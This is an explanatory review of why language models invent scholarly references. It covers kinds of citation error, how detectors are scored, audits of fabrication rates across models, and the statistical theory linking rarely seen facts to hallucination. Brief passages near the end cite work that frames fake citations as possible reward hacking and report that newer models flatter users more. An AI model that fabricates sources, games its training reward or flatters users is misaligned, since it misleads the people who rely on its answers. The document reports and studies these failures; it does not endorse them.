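# Why language models invent references, and how well the inventions can be detected

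## What counts as an invented reference

A language model is a computer program that writes text; chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. When people ask such a program for sources, it often supplies references to papers, court cases or web pages that do not exist. These references look right because they have plausible authors, a title in the vocabulary of the field, a journal, a year and page numbers, all in the correct order. Researchers call them hallucinated citations or ghost citations but disagree on which errors these terms cover, so two teams can check the same reference list and report very different rates of hallucinated citations.

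### How a model writes a reference

A language model generates text one token, a word or fragment of a word, at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from training, in which software goes through a huge collection of existing text and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to give the token that came next a higher probability. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, compares the result to a phone's autocomplete, which will insert a made-up name or date because it sounds right. The comparison greatly understates what current models can do, but it correctly implies that no step in generating the text consults a list of publications.

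A model answers from memory when it writes references using only what training left in its weights. "Memory" is a loose word here. The model may reproduce a famous paper's reference word for word, because the same string of tokens occurred so often in its training text. For an obscure paper, the weights may hold little more than general patterns, such as which surnames are common in the field and how its titles are usually worded.

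In retrieval augmentation, software searches the web or a database and adds the documents it finds to the text that the model continues. The model is then likely to copy the real record from those documents token by token. But its weights still produce every token, so it can also write a reference that none of the documents contains.

References are also unusually easy to imitate. Each consists of a few fields: title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year, and often an identifier such as a DOI, the permanent code that publishers and archives assign to a publication. Within one citation style, the order and punctuation of the fields hardly vary, and training text is full of examples. The contents of the fields are harder to get right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains that spelling and parentheses follow consistent patterns, so errors in them disappear as models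 grow, whereas no pattern predicts a pet's birthday. A page range is similarly unpredictable, because a paper's subject doesn't determine which page it starts on.

### An invented marketing paper

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model with training data up to June 2024, for recent academic papers on RFM analysis, and told it which fields to give in which order. RFM stands for recency, frequency and monetary value; marketers use it to rank customers by how recently they bought, how often they buy and how much they spend. The model returned a 2010 article on RFM and customer lifetime value (CLV) that does not exist.

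| Field | What the model wrote | Closest real publication |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Chitturi, P.; Raghunathan, B.; Sciandra, R.; Sikora, J. | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan wrote a 2007 paper on emotions and product preferences with Vijay Mahajan. Niimi names no source for the other two |
| Title, opening | "RFM and CLV: Using" | A 2005 paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee, which goes on "iso-value curves for customer base analysis" |
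| Title, remainder | "Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | None |
| Journal | Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice | A real journal, in which Richard Webber published a history of the field in 2013 |
| Year, volume, pages | 2010, 12(1), 1–10 | None |

Two surnames, the start of a title and a journal match three separate publications, none of which is the cited paper. Even the surnames have the wrong initials. The numbers match nothing, but they are plausible. Webber's article appeared in volume 14, and counting back one volume a year from 2013 puts volume 12 within a year or so of 2010. A marketing scholar would recognise most of this reference and might well accept it. Niimi infers the borrowing from resemblance. Nobody has traced the individual tokens to those three publications, and other marketing texts presumably use the phrase "RFM and CLV" too.

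### A scale of errors

The most extreme invented references cite works that are entirely made up. A paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, cited "John Smith and Jane Doe" for an article about avatars in virtual environments and gave an IEEE journal, volume and page range. The journal never published the article, and the DOI and web address were also false. The detection company GPTZero published this example in a set of 100 false references from 53 accepted NeurIPS papers. Ansari sorted the 100 references by type and put 66 in a class for those with no overlap with any real work. That count is uncertain because he classified them all alone and the class includes references like this one, whose journal is real.

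Other references, such as the RFM paper, blend several real works. Some blends include a working identifier. One of the NeurIPS references, to a paper on "few-shot learning", gave a valid preprint number that opens a different paper by different people. A reviewer who clicks on it sees a real article and may look no further. Both wholly invented and blended references count as fabricated because the work they cite does not exist.

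An altered reference points to a real work but gets one or more details wrong. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, describe one from a 2025 paper on computing education. The reference cites a real article about solving programming problems with Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but changes the year from 2023 to 2024 and credits the article to three people who did not write it. As far as the team could find, those three have never published together. Milder cases are far more common. For example, another reference in their data omits Huang and Liu from the middle of a six-author list but is otherwise usable.

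In an unsupported citation, every field of the reference is correct, but the source does not say what the author cites it for. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, repeat a classic example in which the claim that immediate memory span stays intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, is attributed to sources that never mention the syndrome.

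The line between blended and altered references is a matter of judgement. The Copilot reference could be a real paper with the wrong authors or an invented paper with a borrowed title. Most teams decide by the title, but not all do. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, class a reference as hallucinated if any field contradicts the record, so a real paper cited with the wrong year counts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, would not count it, because they include only titles that do not exist. The test set *CiteAudit* (2026) treats errors in two or more fields as the most severe form of fabrication, which would rank a real paper with the wrong venue and DOI as more severe than a paper that does not exist.

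These choices affect the counts considerably. When Denny and colleagues applied an adapted version of Li's codes to 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the record, they coded 225 as hallucinations, mostly because an author was missing. For their own count, they therefore treated a reference as invented only if its bibliographic details were verifiably false and repeated searches found no valid record. They did not count incomplete references if the details given were correct. These choices also affect how detectors rank. In *HALLMARK*, a benchmark that tests reference checkers on 14 types of error, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) found that a different tool came first when they treated flags on altered references as false accusations.

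What it takes to catch an error depends on where it falls on the scale.

| Kind of error | Searching a database for the title | Comparing every field with the record | Reading the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented | Finds nothing | No record to compare | No source to read |
| Blended | Usually finds nothing | Exposes an identifier that belongs to another work | No source to read |
| Altered | Usually finds the real work | Shows the wrong details | Not needed |
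| Unsupported | Finds the work | Everything agrees | The only way to tell |

A failed search is weaker evidence that a reference was invented than it seems. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a 2018 article on detecting hardware tampering that they could find only in other people's reference lists. They suspect it is an internal or restricted paper, but they counted it as a ghost citation because their definition covers everything that an extensive search cannot trace.

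### Wrong references before language models

None of these errors is new. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* opens with a warning to readers from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that the sources behind superscript numbers may be misquoted "and occasionally even imaginary".

Copying explains a good part of the older errors in references. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, looked at 4,300 citations of one famous physics paper and found 196 misprints, of which only 45 were distinct. The most common one appeared in 78 reference lists. Two people rarely mistype the same page number in the same way, so nearly all the repeats must be copies. If everyone who made a new misprint had consulted the original, and everyone who repeated one had not, then the share of citers who consulted it is 45/196, or about 23 percent.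 This is an upper bound because some new misprints were surely made while copying, and with a fuller model the two estimated about 20 percent. The estimate assumes that people who copy a reference have not read the paper. They argue that exceptions are rare, but they have no direct evidence of it. Their later *Theory of citing* (2011) describes an older study of 148 papers that could have picked up a garbled title from a well-known book, which found that 23 percent had.

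Human carelessness can even produce a fabricated reference in the strict sense. The publisher Elsevier once made up an article, "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer and two others, to show authors how to format a reference. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) found 398 citations of it in the Web of Science, a large citation index. Nearly nine in ten were in conference proceedings, apparently because authors filled in a template and forgot to delete the sample reference.

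Unsupported citations were more common than either. Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 studies of medical writing, covering about 32,000 quotations, and found that 16.9 percent were wrong in some way and 8.0 percent were seriously wrong. The rate has not improved since the 1980s.

Older errors can mostly be traced to a source, such as a real paper with a slip in its title or a sample reference in a template, and the same wrong version appears repeatedly. A language model can compose a new false reference on request, with fields that fit together, and often there is no source to find. Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in three preprint collections and one archive of journal articles. The share whose titles matched no known work held roughly steady until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and rose sharply in 2023. They treat the steady part as ordinary error and only the excess as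 invention. Author names in the excess are also 22.2 percent less likely to match any existing researcher.

The test is much less clear for a single reference. Xu and colleagues found a 2022 security paper that cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" from a 2021 conference whose proceedings contain no such paper. ChatGPT is an unlikely source of the error, given the security paper's date. One of the false NeurIPS references that Ansari examined had already appeared in the first version of an earlier preprint. He thinks a model reproduced it from polluted training text, but the authors may also have copied it, as people always have.

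### How to score a detector

Anyone who screens reference lists has to distinguish invented references from these ordinary errors. Recall and precision are standard measures of how well a detector does this. Recall is the share of false references that it flags, and precision is the share of its flagged references that are false. Precision falls sharply when the base rate, the share of all references that are false, is low.

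On Kim and colleagues' benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging references from memory, caught 47.6 percent of the invented references and wrongly flagged 5.0 percent of the real ones. Suppose a conference runs it on 10,000 references, 2 percent of them invented, a rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic.

- Of the 200 false references, it flags about 95.
- Of the 9,800 real ones, it flags 490.
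- Precision is 95/585, or about 16 percent, so five flags in six accuse an innocent author.

If 5,000 of the 10,000 references were false, the same detector with the same error rates would have a precision of about 90 percent. Slightly more than half the entries in Kim's main test set are false, which is fair for comparing tools but misleading for predicting how much work they will create for an editor.

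This arithmetic affected Xu and colleagues' results. Their software checked 2.2 million references from 56,381 conference papers and flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking the flags by hand and confirmed 739 as invalid, a precision of 29 percent. Recall is harder to estimate. The team also checked 400 of the references that the software had passed and found nothing wrong, but if only a few references in every 10,000 are false, a sample of 400 will usually contain none, even if the software misses many false ones.

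Some detectors score how suspect each reference is and leave the cut-off to the user. Researchers report the AUC for these detectors, which is the chance that a random false reference scores higher than a random real one. Suppose two false references score 0.9 and 0.4, and three real ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The false reference scores higher in five of the six possible false-real pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so a detector with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms when few of the references are false.

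## How often models invent references when answering from memory

Early versions of ChatGPT invented a large share of their references. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write short papers, each citing at least five scholarly sources, on 42 questions typical of first-year university writing courses, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge. They then looked for every reference in databases, library catalogues and publishers' websites, and browsed the journal issue before concluding that an article was invented. They found that 55 percent of GPT-3.5's 222 references and 18 percent of GPT-4's 414 cited works that do not exist.

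The researchers counted a work as real if its title and authors matched or nearly matched those of an actual publication. This rule was fairly lenient, since a real article placed in the wrong journal passed. Among the references to real works, 43 percent of GPT-3.5's and 24 percent of GPT-4's had at least one substantive error, most often in the year, volume or page numbers. Overall, about 26 percent of GPT-3.5's references and 62 percent of GPT-4's were both real and free of substantive errors. Book chapters were invented most often. GPT-4 invented 70 percent of the chapters it cited, though it cited only 23, compared with 8 percent of the books.

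The rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed when the task and the definition of a hallucinated reference changed. In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli and colleagues (2024) asked models for studies that met the criteria of 11 systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a question. They called a reference hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. By that definition, 39.6 percent of GPT-3.5's references were hallucinated, as were 28.6 percent of GPT-4's and 91.4 percent of those from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Walters and Wilder had found rates of 55 percent for GPT-3.5 and 18 percent for GPT-4.

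### Two audits that disagree

Audits of newer models use software to check far more references. Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten small and mid-sized models on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine and AI language research. Naser asked each model for at least eight papers per topic and told it to cite only papers it was confident exist. He asked for the most influential papers in one version of the prompt and for recent advances in another, and ran each version three times. His software looked up 69,557 references in three databases and classified 41.7 percent of them as false. The rate ranged from 11.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

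Xu and colleagues, who also checked the conference papers described earlier, asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science. In each prompt, they named a field and a representative paper, required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references, and did not allow an empty answer. Of the 331,809 references that their software could parse, 50.3 percent matched no known title. The rate ranged from 14.2 percent for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.9 percent for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. The team checked 400 of the unmatched references by hand and confirmed the software's result for 392.

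Xu's team ran half of its prompts with web search and step-by-step reasoning switched on and pooled the results, so these headline rates don't measure memory alone. The setting made little difference for most models but a large one for GPT-5, whose rate was 42.5 percent with both switched off and 50.9 percent in the pooled results.

The two audits tested two of the same models, and each audit included a member of the GPT-5 family. The table uses Xu's results without search. Naser scored each reference out of 100 on how closely it resembled a real publication, and his two columns differ only in the score a reference needed to pass.

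| Model | Judged false by Xu, title match | Judged false by Naser, 80 points to pass | Judged false by Naser, 65 points to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.7% | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.2% | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 42.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | Not tested | 11.4% | 9.3% |

No single correction reconciles these figures. At Naser's stricter threshold, DeepSeek's rate is about twice what Xu's team found, while Llama's is a quarter lower. Even more oddly, GPT-5-mini's rate is about a quarter of GPT-5's, although it is the smaller model and should have memorized fewer papers. In the two families where Naser compared a larger model with a smaller one, the larger model did better.

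### What the matching rule changes

Naser's score gives a reference up to 60 points for its title, 20 for its authors and 20 for its year, and counts it as real if the total is at least 80. If a model gives the exact title of a real paper but the wrong year, and earns half of the points for authors, the reference scores 60 + 0 + 10 = 70 and counts as hallucinated although the paper exists. Xu's software would accept the same reference because it compares only titles, which must be at least 90 percent similar. That threshold allows a difference of a word or two in a long title.

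Naser also recalculated his rates with a threshold of 65. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 45.3 to 16.7 percent, and the combined rate for all ten models fell from 41.7 to 17.4 percent. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 moved from sixth place to last in the ranking.

The lower threshold is the better guide to whether a work exists. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 references from each of two score bands. It found 71 of the 75 that scored between 65 and 79, and 8 of the 75 that scored lower. If those shares hold for the whole set, about 17 percent of all the references cite works that don't exist. Most of the others in the 41.7 percent that scored below 80 cite real works with wrong or missing details. The estimate depends on a language model's judgement of 150 references, but even if it were off by a fairly large amount, more of the references below 80 would cite real works than invented ones.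 Naser's main rates are therefore upper bounds on fabrication, as he says in one passage, though he calls them conservative in another.

The matching rule could explain the whole disagreement about DeepSeek, whose 14.0 percent at the lower threshold is almost the same as Xu's 14.7 percent. But using the lower threshold makes the disagreement about Llama much larger.

### A total lower than both of its parts

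When Naser asked for recent papers, 74.1 percent of the references failed the strict threshold. When he asked for influential ones, 55.0 percent did. His overall rate, 41.7 percent, is lower than both, so the total must include other references that failed much less often.

Naser does not discuss this in the paper, but the appendix suggests an answer. In another set of prompts, Naser gave the models a list of candidate papers and told them to pick the five most relevant. A model that follows this instruction copies its references from the prompt instead of recalling them.

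The published counts allow a rough reconstruction.

- Naser collected 15,150 responses, or 1,515 per model.
- With 101 topics and three repeats, the two requests for references from memory account for 606 responses per model.
- A control condition that asked for no references accounts for 303.
- The remaining 606 responses must come from the prompts with a supplied list. At five picks each, they would yield 3,030 references per model, or 30,300 in total.

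By this estimate, about 44 percent of the references in the audit did not come from memory. The estimate fits the rest of the data well. For eight of the ten models, subtracting 3,030 leaves between six and ten references for each from-memory prompt, close to the eight that Naser requested. The estimate is also consistent with the overall rate if about 12 percent of the picks failed to match a database record, which could happen when a model leaves out a year or the software misreads an entry.

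The two exceptions are GPT-5-mini and the even smaller GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-mini gave 3,555 references in all, so only about 525 would have come from memory, fewer than one per prompt. Its 11.4 percent would then mostly measure how accurately it copied from a list. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained these models to cite only when their confidence is high, which would also explain why GPT-5-mini gave so few references. Either way, the figure doesn't show that GPT-5-mini recalls references four times as reliably as GPT-5. Naser has released the full set of references, so others should be able to count them separately for each kind of prompt.

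Removing the picks would raise the other rates too. At the lower threshold, DeepSeek's rate could rise to at most 22 percent and Llama's to 19 percent. Llama's rate would still be far below the 44.2 percent that Xu's team measured.

### Subjects and quotas

Part of the remaining difference between studies probably comes from the subjects they chose. Averaged over Xu's 13 models, 28.8 percent of references in computational linguistics were false, compared with 80.2 percent in digital libraries. DeepSeek was the best model overall, but its rate ranged from 2.6 percent in computer vision to 52.5 percent in a miscellaneous category. An audit of only the popular fields would have given much lower rates for the same models. A quarter of Naser's topics were in AI and language processing, the field where his models did best.

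The instructions also differed. Naser's prompt limited the models to papers they were confident exist, so they could in principle stop early, although it also called for at least eight. Xu's prompt repeated that the model must supply the exact number, and it required "realistic and credible" references, which a plausible invention could satisfy. Xu's team found no consistent difference between requests for 10, 20 and 30 references, so the length of the list does not seem to matter much. But every request set a fixed quota, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a model may give fewer.

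GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, invented references at very different rates depending on the task. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two studies by Algaba and others. In one, the researchers removed the details of citations from 166 machine-learning papers and had GPT-4o and two other models suggest references for them. Between 32 and 36 percent of the suggestions did not exist. In the other, GPT-4o generated 274,000 references for 10,000 papers from many disciplines, and 50 to 60 percent did not exist. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), Linardon, Jarman and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own literature reviews on mental health, and only 19.9 percent of the references were fabricated. A model writing its own review can build the text around papers it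 can recall accurately, instead of having to find a reference for each gap in someone else's paper.

According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), prompts and rules also vary among other studies, so a difference of ten or twenty points between two studies is weak evidence that the models differ. Comparisons within a single study are more informative.

### Obscure topics and recent papers

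In Naser's audit, the share of references judged false was 26.6 percent in AI and language processing, 39.4 percent in biomedicine, 41.8 percent in climate and environmental science and 50.1 percent in structural engineering. He attributes the differences between fields to training data. AI researchers post most of their papers freely online, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals, whose papers appear less often on the web. This is plausible, but the databases used to check the references could produce a similar pattern. If they cover engineering less completely than AI, more real engineering papers will fail the check.

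Linardon and colleagues avoided most of this problem by staying within one discipline and searching for each reference by hand. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders, one a general overview and the other a specialised review of digital treatments, such as apps and online programmes. They chose disorders that differ in how much research and public attention they receive. Their rule was close to Walters and Wilder's.

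| Disorder | General review | Specialised review | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 fabricated | 3 of 33 | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 29% |

Depression is by far the best known of the three disorders, and GPT-4o invented references for it at about a fifth of the rate for the other two. A lack of research may also explain why GPT-4o invented nearly half of the references in its specialised reviews of binge eating. Researchers have run more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression but only about a dozen for binge eating, so the model had few real papers to recall.

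Body dysmorphic disorder fits this pattern less well. It has even fewer digital trials, yet the specialised review had a lower fabrication rate than the general one. This may be chance, since there was only one review in each condition. The references in a review also depend on one another, because a model that starts inventing may continue, so the 176 references are weaker evidence than 176 independent answers would be. The low rate for depression is better supported because it appeared in both depression reviews. The difference between general and specialised prompts is much less certain and was not statistically significant across all six reviews.

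Recent papers are also harder for models to recall. All ten models Naser tested invented a larger share of references when he asked for advances from 2020 to 2025 than when he asked for the most influential papers. The gap ranged from 12 percentage points for GPT-5-mini to 24 for Llama 4 Scout. This is probably because some recent papers came out after a model's training data ended, and others had not yet been mentioned in many other texts.

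Xu's team found an even steeper rise in false references when they sorted them by the year the model gave, from 27.6 percent of those dated 2000 to 98.8 percent of those dated 2025. These are not failure rates for recalling papers from those years, because the model invents the year along with the rest of a false reference. A model that put recent dates on its made-up papers would produce the same pattern even if it recalled real recent papers fairly well. Naser's comparison is better evidence that recency causes errors, because he varied the request and kept the topics the same.

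### Tests in medicine

*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, March 2026) reports a small medical test that separates invented references from flawed ones. Seifi and Seyfi chose ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries, strokes and similar emergencies. For each topic, they asked each of three chatbots, in paid web versions with browsing turned off, for exactly ten peer-reviewed references from 2020 or later and told it not to fabricate any. Two specialists checked all 300 references without knowing which chatbot had produced each one.

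| Model | Any error | Completely fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 50% |

The first column counts references with errors as small as a mistyped author name or page number. The second counts only references that the specialists could not trace in any source they searched. For GPT-5.3, more than two thirds of the references fall under the first definition and about a quarter under the second.

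Errors clustered by topic. All ten of Grok-4's references on dangerously high pressure inside the skull were accurate, but nine of its ten on complications of a burst brain aneurysm were fabricated. GPT-5.3 fabricated seven of ten on skull pressure and none on targeted temperature management. Because each model answered each topic only once, its hundred references are closer to ten independent observations than to a hundred. After allowing for this, Seifi and Seyfi could not establish a difference in fabrication between GPT-5.3 and Grok-4. DeepSeek did clearly better than both, which agrees with Xu's results, where a later DeepSeek model ranked first and a faster version of Grok 4 ranked third from last.

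Asking for papers from 2020 onwards made the task harder, for the reasons given above. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a much larger orthopaedic test, found a lower fabrication rate. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 questions from clinical guidelines, and 195 of the 2,736 references it gave (7.1 percent) were fabricated. Fewer than half of all the references were correct in every detail. The researchers used the default version of ChatGPT, which can search the web, so search may partly explain the low rate.

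All of these tests concern scholarly publications, and their rates do not apply to court cases. A case citation has different parts, such as the names of the parties, the court and the volume in which the decision appears, and different sources record it. Naser lists law among the areas that his four fields cannot represent.

### Do newer models invent fewer references?

Later comparisons are less encouraging than Walters and Wilder's, in which a drop from 55 to 18 percent suggested that the problem might soon disappear. Two years later, Linardon's team used nearly the same rule for counting a reference as invented and found a rate of 19.9 percent for GPT-4o, no better than GPT-4's. Their test may have been harder, though, because they asked for at least 20 sources per review instead of five, and two of their three disorders were relatively obscure.

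Naser compared successive models from two companies. The rate fell from 45.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini, but the doubts about the GPT-5-mini figure apply here too. The rate rose from 48.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 19.2 to 22.8 percent at the lower threshold. Naser offers several explanations, including changes in the training data, but has no evidence to choose between them.

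*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) is the broadest comparison across model generations. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published biomedical papers and asked 26 models, released between March 2023 and May 2026, to supply it without web search. A response counted as fabricated if its title matched no paper in any of four indexes, and a person reviewed every near match. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4 percent were fabricated. The rate was 35.3 percent for the five models first released in 2026.

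The passages were atypical because in 50 of the 69, the removed reference was a fabrication that had reached print, so there was no original paper to find. The team chose these passages to see whether the same text would lead models to invent a reference again. It often did, but the models almost never produced the published fabrication. The scoring was lenient, however, because any real paper counted, whether or not it supported the passage, so a model could succeed by naming a well-known paper on a related subject.

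For every developer with models of several sizes in the test, the smallest model cited a real paper with a working identifier least often. Meta's Llama 4 Scout did so in 2.2 percent of responses, compared with 36.5 percent for the larger Llama 4 Maverick. The smallest model of all, Mistral's Ministral 3B, never did, and it fabricated references in 98.4 percent of responses. The improvement in the 2026 models may partly reflect newer training data, which would include more of the papers they needed to recall.

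Even the best models often got a real paper's details wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8 percent of responses, but it also got the journal, year and authors right in only 48.1 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on this stricter measure, at 54.6 percent. Most of the remaining errors were in the author lists.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2 percent of all responses. It also declined to give a reference in 52.1 percent of responses, saying that it could not supply reliable details, and 21.3 percent of the references it did give were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, rarely declined and had a fabrication rate of 13.0 percent. Opus 4.8 therefore produces fewer false references per request, but a reference from Sonnet 4.5 is more likely to be real. Someone who sends hundreds of requests and cannot check the answers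 might prefer Opus 4.8. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular reference needs the fabrication rate among references given. Most studies publish either that rate or the rate per request, but not both. The omission matters little when models almost always answer, but a great deal when they often decline.

None of these tests includes a model released after May 2026, so they provide no comparable rate for the newest ones. Reports from November 2026 differ somewhat. Gubailovsky, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"), describes a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models change over time. It found that the newest models almost never cite papers that do not exist. That rate would be far below the 35.3 percent in Topaz's test, but if the models could search, it would reveal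 less about how often they invent references from memory. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) is more cautious, saying that newer models invent references less often but still do so.

General tests of factual memory are not enough to show how often models invent references, because a model can become more willing to answer without becoming more reliable. Anthropic reports such a case in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which gives the model's test results. On factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score was lower by less than the margin of error.

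## Why rarely cited works are misremembered

Models invent references more often for obscure subjects and recent papers, which suggests that they misremember works that their training text rarely mentions. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved a version of this idea in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their theorem sets a minimum rate at which a certain kind of model must produce false statements, even if everything in its training data is true. They point out that the theorem does not fit references neatly, and that invented references have other causes as well.

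### Facts that appear once

The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Kalai and Vempala's example is that a woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Most details of a reference are arbitrary in the same way.

The theorem also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days forecast to have a 30 percent chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it produces with the same probability, say one in a million, each make up, on average, one in a million of the statements in ordinary text. Initial training pushes models towards calibration because it rewards them for matching the frequencies in their training text.

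The missing mass is the chance that the next fact from the same source is one that the training data did not contain. Nobody can count absent facts directly, but the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, infers their share from the facts that are barely present:

missing mass ≈ facts that appear exactly once ÷ number of samples

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 mentions of scholarly works, and 200 works are mentioned only once. The estimate is 200/1,000, so about 20 percent of further mentions from the same source should be of works not in the collection. To see why, suppose we remove one mention at random and treat it as the next to arrive. Its work is missing from the other 999 mentions only if it was mentioned once, which is true for 200 of the 1,000 mentions.

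Kalai and Vempala prove that, with at least 99 percent probability,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ plausible false ones) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. If a fifth of ordinary mentions are of works that the model has not seen, a calibrated model must spend about a fifth of its output on unseen works too. It has no information about which of them exist. Nearly all the plausible candidates are false, so nearly all of that fifth will be false.

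The error terms matter for small collections. With 1,000 mentions, 7/√n is 0.22, which is more than the estimate of 0.20, so the theorem gives no minimum rate of invention. With a million mentions, 7/√n falls to 0.007. If plausible false references outnumber real ones by a million to one, the term before 7/√n is only 0.0003. With the same share seen once, a perfectly calibrated model must then invent at least 19.3 percent of its references.

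In general, the minimum error rate cannot be much higher than this. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple program that, in a case like this one, repeats a fact from its training data 80 percent of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. The program is useless as a language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and is wrong at most 20 percent of the time.

A model that only repeated its training data would also avoid the bound entirely. It would never invent anything, but it would give no probability to the 20 percent of mentions that are new, so its miscalibration would cancel the first term. The theorem therefore describes a conflict between predicting text well and writing only true things. Later training can make a model more truthful by giving up some predictive accuracy, and in a 2025 sequel Kalai and others examine why it often doesn't.

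### What the theorem assumes

Kalai and Vempala assume that the training documents are independent samples from a world that does not change, that each document contains at most one fact and no errors, and that the model writes without a prompt. They chose most of these conditions to make the model's task easier, because a minimum that holds even in an ideal world is more informative. They concede that messier real text might help the model in some ways, for example if facts are easier to learn when a document contains several.

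The argument relies more heavily on two other assumptions. The first is that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, which is clearly the case for references. The second is that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. The proof still works if some are moderately more likely than others, but the bound gets weaker.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) argue that the equal-likelihood assumption fails in science. If it held, a model could almost never state a fact it had not read, and discovery would be impossible. They add a group of promising candidates, such as chemical formulas that resemble known materials, each with a moderate chance of being right. If that chance is one half, a model guessing from this group makes, on average, one discovery for every false guess. In experiments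 on materials and gene regulation, models made more correct new predictions when more of their training facts appeared only once.

The equal-likelihood assumption seems closer to the truth for references. A paper titled "Part I" makes a "Part II" more likely, and an author's known subjects narrow the possibilities, but background knowledge cannot supply the exact wording of an unread title together with the right co-authors and page numbers.

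Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem's main prediction by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They used film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year to train very simple models that choose each word based on the one before. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the output was not entirely false when every fact appeared only once.

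They found an effect in the same direction when they trained four small language models on made-up biographies. Repeating some of the training examples could also lower the error rate without changing how many facts appeared once. The repetition made the models overconfident about the repeated facts, so they wrote fewer doubtful ones. In the model T5-Small, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40 percent. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, late repetition increased false statements, and early repetition cut them by only 8 to 10 percent.

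### Most works appear more than once

Few references, however, seem to be facts that appear only once in training data. In their abstract, Kalai and Vempala list articles and books among the things that tend to appear repeatedly, and see "no statistical reason" why initial training should make models hallucinate about them. They explain in a footnote that even a paper nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on institutional web pages and in several indexes. They make an exception for extremely recent works, perhaps those published within the last day. They conclude that there is "no inherent statistical necessity to hallucinate reference titles" and suggest limited model capacity as another possible cause.

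This position is more cautious than the paper's title suggests, and it is also a conjecture. The paper includes no count of how often works appear in any training set, and it introduces the point with "one could imagine". Developers remove duplicate pages from training data, as the paper notes, so some works mentioned repeatedly must end up mentioned only once. The argument also applies best to titles. A CV or a blog post may give a paper's title without its page range, so parts of a reference could appear only once even if the title appears ten times.

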